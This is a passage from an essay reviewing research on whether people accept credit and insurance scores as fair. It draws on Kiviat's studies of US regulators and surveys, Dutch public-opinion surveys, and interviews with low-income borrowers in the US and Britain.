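The sociologists Greta Krippner and Daniel Hirschman think scoring weakens protest in a more basic way, by making it hard for people to see what they have in common. In 2022 they compared credit with car insurance. A traditional insurer puts each driver in a class, such as unmarried women of 20 with driver training who drive for pleasure, and charges everyone in the class the same. A credit scorer gives points for separate attributes and adds them up, so two people with quite different attributes can get the same total.

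They illustrate the difference with the National Organization for Women, which campaigned on both insurance and credit. The group fought insurers for years and sued them in Pennsylvania for overcharging people who drove few miles, many of them women. It lost the suit, although the state's regulators banned pricing by sex. Its credit campaign faded soon after lenders adopted scoring. Women could no longer easily show that sex was the reason for a refusal.

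In *The Duality of Categories and Attributes*, their part of the 2025 exchange, Fourcade and Healy answer that classes and attributes are two views of the same data. Their example is a table of car crashes sorted by sex, place and seat belt use. Among urban women without belts, 996 were injured and 7,287 weren't, a risk factor of 996 ÷ 7,287, or 0.137. For rural women without belts, the factor is 0.300. A statistical model can produce the same figures by giving each driver points for individual attributes, but the match is exact only if the model also allows for combinations, such as being both rural and unbelted. A simple scorecard that adds up separate points loses some of that detail.

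Krippner and Hirschman accept the mathematics but reply that it doesn't describe how people experience these categories. A woman knows she is a woman before an insurer sets her premium, whereas "subprime borrower" is a category that lenders invented. They have partly retreated from their original claim, and now say that people whom lenders refuse share that experience and could organise around it, though they are less likely to do so.

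Fourcade and Healy argue that modern scores get their moral force from the claim to record what people do, whether the data arrive as classes or as attributes. The campaign in Pennsylvania supports them, because the women there asked insurers to look at miles driven, which is behaviour, rather than sex. People on the losing side of the old system had demanded to be judged by their conduct, which helps to explain why such judgment is hard to object to now.

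Insurance, Krippner's counterexample to the ordinal society, has been slower than credit to judge people by their conduct. Insurers that use driving data tend to place a customer in a demographic class before they adjust the price for behaviour. Fourcade and Healy attribute the difference mainly to law, because the states regulate insurance while strong federal rules govern credit. Krippner and Hirschman point out that American insurers could already price individual risk factors around 1900 but made little use of the technique, because it clashed with their professional norms and with the idea of a shared pool. Credit may therefore be an unusually favourable case for the theory, and other industries will not necessarily develop in the same way.

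### What borrowers said

Laws and hearings don't show whether borrowers agreed with the official case for scoring. Fourcade and Healy have comments from only a few borrowers, mostly from focus groups on payday lending that the Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer organisation, held in 2010.

Black participants generally viewed payday lenders more favourably, saying that the lenders were there for them when banks were not. White participants, who were more used to ordinary bank credit, spoke of "loans from hell" and compared the business to slavery. Fourcade and Healy conclude that exclusion helped to make people accept it, because those who expect little from banks come to see expensive credit as normal. But people can accept expensive credit as normal without thinking it is deserved, and Fourcade and Healy themselves quote Bourdieu's remark that such resignation is compatible with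 "a revolutionary intention".

K.C., the co-owner of a laundromat, comes closer to agreeing with his own rating. He told the sociologist Sudhir Venkatesh that he "wouldn't lend myself no money", given his credit and his debts. He accepts the lender's prediction, but in the same conversation he compares applying to a bank with being a dog that gets beaten, which suggests he doesn't think he has earned that treatment. The payday customer who did call the loans fair gave reasons unrelated to merit: borrowers know what they will pay, and the lender takes a risk on them without checking their credit.

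## What disputes and surveys show about whether people accept scores as fair

American car insurers began using credit scores to set premiums in the early 1990s, and officials have disputed the practice with them for about thirty years. In *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019), the sociologist Barbara Kiviat used this dispute to examine Fourcade and Healy's claim that records of past behaviour make unequal treatment look deserved. She drew on more than 6,600 pages of documents and 28 hours of recordings, much of it from hearings and meetings of regulators and legislators. The officials cared about what drivers deserved, but this led many of them to object to the scores.

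### Actuarial fairness

Car insurance was an unlikely place for this objection because unfairness has a technical meaning there. Most states have banned "unfair discrimination" in car insurance since the early twentieth century, but under the principle of actuarial fairness, a price difference is unfair only if it doesn't match a difference in expected cost. Suppose drivers in one group have a 5 per cent chance of making a $6,000 claim each year, and drivers in another have an 8 per cent chance. Ignoring the insurer's expenses, the fair premiums are 0.05 × $6,000 = $300 and 0.08 × $6,000 = $480, regardless of why the second group costs more.

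An older view of insurance, usually called solidarity, is that the lucky help to pay for the unlucky. If the two groups were the same size, the insurer could charge everyone $390. Insurance researchers still treat solidarity and actuarial fairness as rival ideas of fairness, as *α-Fair Insurance Pricing* (2026) does. But actuarial fairness has long dominated American car insurance. The laws began as a way to stop insurers from ruining each other in price wars, and regulators and insurers only later came to see them as fairness to customers.

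Credit scores predict insurance claims well, and within a few years most people on both sides accepted this. The dispute continued even though, by the industry's own principle, accurate prediction should have settled it. At least 17 states held full investigations, Congress held five hearings, and state legislators passed dozens of laws to restrict the scores. By 2016 every state limited their use in some way, though only four banned it outright.

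### Why would debts predict car claims?

Officials wanted to know what a driver's debts had to do with her car. Insurers replied that they had never had to explain why a prediction worked. At a Florida hearing in 2009, the actuary Michael Miller said that nobody could explain any risk factor in that way, and that even past accidents don't cause future ones. But Kiviat argues that most officials wanted a plausible explanation that showed who was to blame, rather than scientific proof of a cause.

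The insurance industry attributed both unpaid debts and bad driving to carelessness. An insurance executive told a Michigan hearing in 2002 that people who don't repay their debts are probably the same people who ignore stop signs and red lights. If so, a low score is a sign of bad character, and officials were generally willing to let insurers charge irresponsible people more.

Other officials thought the explanation was money, because the scores predict claims rather than accidents. Suppose Ruth and Daniel, the two imaginary borrowers, each cause $700 of damage to their own cars. Ruth has savings, and her policy makes her pay the first $1,000, so she makes no claim. Daniel can't afford the repair, and his policy makes him pay only the first $250, so he claims $450. They drive equally badly, but Daniel costs his insurer more. Jay Bradford, the insurance commissioner of Arkansas, made this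 argument in 2009, saying that brokers advise better-off customers not to claim for small losses, while someone on the minimum wage has no choice. In 2010, a congressman asked a panel whether credit scores predict accidents. He had to repeat the question several times before a witness said he had seen no study showing that they do.

Under actuarial fairness, Daniel should pay more whichever explanation is right. Officials who considered what he deserved could accept the higher price only if carelessness was the reason. Fourcade and Healy expect people to read a record as a series of choices and forget the circumstances behind it. These officials noticed that the circumstances were missing and tried to take them into account.

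### Taking the score apart

The officials also asked why people had low scores. Illness, divorce, unemployment and avoiding debt came up repeatedly as reasons. David Woodward, a Michigan state representative, described grandparents who had paid cash for everything and so had little credit history. He thought it absurd to charge them more. Georgia's insurance commissioner asked how a lender's failure to report what a customer owed could count against the customer.

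People also disputed whether racial differences in insurance scores were fair. In 2007 the Federal Trade Commission reported that more than a quarter of the African Americans in its sample had scores in the lowest tenth, and only 3 per cent had scores in the highest tenth. Defenders replied that the scores predicted claims within every racial group. Critics said that people could not deserve higher prices because of other people's discrimination.

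During the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, many scores fell because lenders had cut their customers' credit limits. The head of insurance scores at Fair Isaac, the company behind FICO, responded that customers could still control how much they owed. Insurers and scoring companies had insisted that only prediction mattered, but under pressure they also argued that people were responsible for their scores. This supports Fourcade and Healy's account of how institutions present scores, although officials often rejected the companies' argument.

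Kiviat calls the officials' response "de-commensuration". Commensuration means putting different things on a common scale, as a credit score does with a person who lost her job and a person who ignored his bills. De-commensuration means taking that scale apart because it treats morally different people as the same. The main example is a model law written by an association of state legislators, which 29 states adopted in whole or in part. It directs insurers to make exceptions for customers whose credit suffered through "extraordinary life circumstances", such as serious illness, the death of a close family member, divorce, identity theft, military service overseas or at least three months of involuntary unemployment.

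This list includes more than bad luck. People choose to divorce, and many choose to join the army, but the legislators thought these choices were justified. They also protected people who shop around for a mortgage. Each lender's credit check can lower a score, so the model law counts several checks within 30 days as one.

The exemptions don't cover everyone whose record is misleading. Daniel missed one pay cheque but kept his job, so he doesn't fit any of the named exemptions. An exemption works best for a single event that a customer can prove, such as a redundancy, and does little for someone whose whole credit history reflects poverty or segregation. The legislators who wrote the model law discussed the effect of scoring on poor and minority drivers but decided not to address it.

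The exemptions also don't affect Ruth, whose good record depends partly on her mother's money. Officials readily agreed that bad luck shouldn't raise a premium, but found it politically impossible to argue that good luck shouldn't lower one. Kiviat thinks this helps explain why bans were so rare. In the earlier example, a ban would move everyone to $390, so each driver in the cheaper group would pay $90 more. Polls in Oregon suggested that voters would approve a ban in 2006. Insurers then spent $5 million campaigning for credit scores. According to Kiviat, the industry turned public opinion against such bans by arguing that people with good scores shouldn't have to subsidise people with bad ones.

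The Oregon vote is the best evidence in Kiviat's study that beliefs about what people deserve protect scoring, specifically beliefs about people with good scores. But those people also stood to lose money, and the vote can't show how much of the opposition came from principle and how much from self-interest.

Kiviat proposes that people will object least to a prediction if it has an explanation they find morally acceptable and groups people in a way that fits common ideas of good and bad behaviour. Devices that record how sharply a driver brakes meet both conditions fairly well, and regulators have hardly questioned them. Some regulators worried about devices that record the time of day someone drives, because these could penalise people who work night shifts.

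This is a narrower theory than Fourcade and Healy's, because under it data about behaviour don't automatically count as fair. The officials still accepted much of the system. They asked whether each driver deserved a higher price, but seldom whether all drivers should share the cost. Like the campaigners against subprime lending, they wanted people to be judged more accurately in the market.

The officials' views are also a limited guide to what drivers thought. Hearings are public performances, and most of the speakers were not there to defend their own credit scores. In a later project for the Russell Sage Foundation, Kiviat planned to interview insurance executives and regulators, which may reveal motives they kept out of the hearings. The dispute also depended on an unusual law that requires American companies to tell customers when their credit records have led to a higher price. Most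 other kinds of scoring have no such rule, so where there is no dispute, people may not know that a company has scored them.

### What the public considers fair

Kiviat (2021), in *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,095 American adults. They rated 16 kinds of data that a car insurer might use and 16 that a lender might use, from 1 (very unfair) to 5 (very fair). The instructions said that, according to the company's own statistical analysis, each kind of data helped to predict claims or missed payments. This probably made the ratings more favourable. The table gives the average ratings for some of the data, with a dash where Kiviat didn't ask.

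| Data | Car insurance | Lending |
|---|---|---|
| Accident history | 4.07 | – |
| Speeding tickets | 3.98 | 2.75 |
| Rent paid on time | – | 3.97 |
| Credit score | 2.76 | 3.82 |
| Hard braking and sharp turning | 3.20 | – |
| Time of day a person drives | 2.63 | – |
| Where a person drives | 2.58 | – |
| Sex | 2.03 | 1.94 |
| Race or ethnicity | 1.77 | 1.86 |
| Websites visited | 1.74 | 1.92 |
| Grocery purchases | 1.70 | 1.97 |

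While 68 per cent of people called the use of credit scores in lending fair, only 36 per cent said the same about car insurance. This is a problem for the idea of eigencapital, which depends on a good record bringing advantages in one market after another. Companies can use a score in a new market, but much of the public doesn't think it is fair to do so.

The low ratings for browsing and shopping are a bigger problem for the theory. Both are behaviour, and people presumably choose which websites to visit, yet respondents rated them about as badly as race, which nobody chooses. Ratings varied even within driving data. Half of the respondents thought it fair to use data on how a person drives, but only about 30 per cent approved of data on where or when.

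Kiviat also asked people to explain some of their ratings. Those who called the use of data fair usually saw a sensible connection between the data and the prediction. Some reasoned that a person who pays other bills on time will probably repay a loan. Others saw the data as a sign of character and used words such as "responsible" and "reckless". Those who called it unfair often said that people could have good or bad reasons for the same behaviour. One person wrote about driving at night, "A person might have to work 3rd shift or be a drug dealer."

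Kiviat argues that the ratings were low because people share no story that connects groceries with car crashes. That is plausible, but she asked for explanations of only seven kinds of data, which didn't include groceries, browsing, race or sex. People may have disliked the use of their shopping and browsing records mainly because it felt like spying.

The answers about character give Fourcade and Healy more support. They had argued that a payment history easily turns into a description of a type of person, and some of Kiviat's respondents reasoned this way. Kiviat concludes that a company would do better to present its data as evidence of character than merely as evidence of behaviour. People who reason this way treat the data as a guide to what someone deserves, but not for every kind of data or in every market.

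The Dutch public seems at least as sceptical. In *Discrimination and AI in Insurance*, Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Bekkum and colleagues (2025) asked 999 Dutch adults about ways of setting insurance premiums. Only data on how a person drives and on the car's top speed scored above the middle of the fairness scale. Step-counter data scored below it, although it also measures behaviour. People thought a practice fairer when they could influence the premium and when the reason seemed logical. They thought it unfair if it made poor people pay more.

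Some Dutch insurers have charged drivers more if their house number included a letter, as in 10A. In Radboud University's *Consumers consider price discrimination by insurers to be unfair*, van Bekkum raises the concern that even insurers can't always explain such differences. Without an explanation, a customer can't see the higher price as her own fault.

People may still trust formulas in general. In an earlier Dutch survey of 958 adults, *Who is the fairest of them all?*, most respondents assumed automated systems make fairer decisions than humans. This fits Fourcade and Healy's point that calculation looks impartial. The insurance survey suggests this general trust doesn't make people accept a particular price.

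People can use a score as the standard for judging whether a decision is fair. In a lending experiment reported in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024), many participants thought an AI model was fair if people with higher credit scores were more likely to get loans, and unfair if people with similar scores got different results. These participants took the score as a measure of merit. Others rejected the score itself, and one called it "an inherently unfair system".

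### How people explain their own scores

Someone can approve of credit scoring but think her own score is wrong, or think scoring is unfair but blame herself for a missed payment. Researchers can't distinguish these cases with surveys about the use of data, and very few have asked people directly whether they deserve their own scores.

Experiments on whether a score changes how people judge someone's character also seem scarce. A hiring study co-written by Rourke O'Brien comes fairly close. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, it found that applicants with bad credit and "black-sounding" names were likely to get lower salaries than white applicants with the same score, and that women with low scores were less likely to get the job. An employer who offers less money may think badly of the applicant's character, but the offer may also reflect prejudice about race or sex.

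The best interviews with people likely to have low scores are in *If I don't have credit, I don't have anything* (Collins, Halpern-Meekin and colleagues, 2023), which draws on conversations with 72 low-income mothers in Louisiana and Minnesota, most of them black or Hispanic. The mothers generally knew about their scores and wanted to raise them. Camille, who was buying a television in instalments to build her credit, said she would have let her phone be cut off before missing a payment. Dominique complained that companies check credit too much, but this made her more determined to improve her score.

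Collins and colleagues conclude that the mothers did not reject the system as illegitimate, and that this acceptance helps keep it in place. The evidence for acceptance is limited, because the interviewers asked how a mother's credit score affected what she could do financially, not whether it was fair or she had earned it. Most answers were about getting a house, a car or a cheaper phone contract, which are practical reasons for wanting a better score.

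The interviews suggest that poor Americans are now more aware of their scores than Fourcade and Healy described in 2013. In a 2021 national survey, 90 per cent of low-income mothers could say how good or bad their credit record was. But one mother, Heather, could not rent a flat in her own name because of her credit, and she called improving it "background noise" while she got through each day.

In *Between a knock at the door and a knock to your score* (2020), Kirwan interviewed 14 clients of a debt advice service in Britain and argued that Fourcade and Healy overestimate how much scores shape people's view of themselves. Many interviewees had stopped trying to improve their scores. They worried more about unpaid rent, which could get them evicted, and unpaid council tax, which could bring bailiffs to the door. At the time, these debts mostly didn't affect credit scores. Some interviewees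 found insolvency a relief, although it would damage their credit record for six years.

Natalia, another of Kirwan's interviewees, refused insolvency because it would hurt her score. She called the score her freedom, and had kept a £2,000 overdraft unused for five years in case she fell ill. Vicky had given up on her own score but told her children to protect theirs and not to "become like me". Her remark comes close to self-blame, though she also said the authorities had taken £147 a week from her benefits until she had nothing coming in.

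It is hard to say from so few interviews which attitude is more common. In the Centre for Responsible Credit's *Crossed wires*, more than two thirds of 30 British borrowers on low to median incomes checked their scores at least once a month. Kirwan found his interviewees through a debt advice service, so they were probably in much worse financial trouble.

People used to good scores can also reject their scores when they change. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, introduced a new scoring method on 17 March 2026 (Huertas, *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, 2026). *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a paper from the German consumer federation vzbv, describes complaints that advice centres received over the next few months. Some customers had dropped from an excellent rating to a much lower one without changing their behaviour. A man with more than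 €300,000 in readily available money and no debts said his new score had harmed him. Others objected to losing points for moving house or switching to a cheaper supplier, and one asked why living on credit for longer should improve a person's score.

These people thought that careful conduct should earn a good score, but objected that their scores didn't match their own view of how careful they were. The federation selected especially striking cases, so the cases can't show how many Germans felt this way. But they suggest that people with high scores may lose the complacency Fourcade and Healy expect of them if their scores suddenly fall. The federation also wants rules for hardship cases, much like the American exemptions for extraordinary life circumstances.

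Brittany Brown, an American copywriter, had an experience much closer to Daniel's. In December 2019 she was several months behind on her rent and missed a $25 credit card payment because she couldn't cover it and forgot to ask for a loan in time. The missed payment lowered a score that was already poor, and it took her several years to recover. Brown knew why it had happened, but in Salon's *Let's normalize talking about our credit histories* (2025) she still described feeling "so much shame and embarrassment". A person can therefore remember her circumstances and still feel ashamed. But Brown may not have thought she deserved the lower score, and she might have felt just as ashamed of being unable to find $25 if nobody had recorded it.
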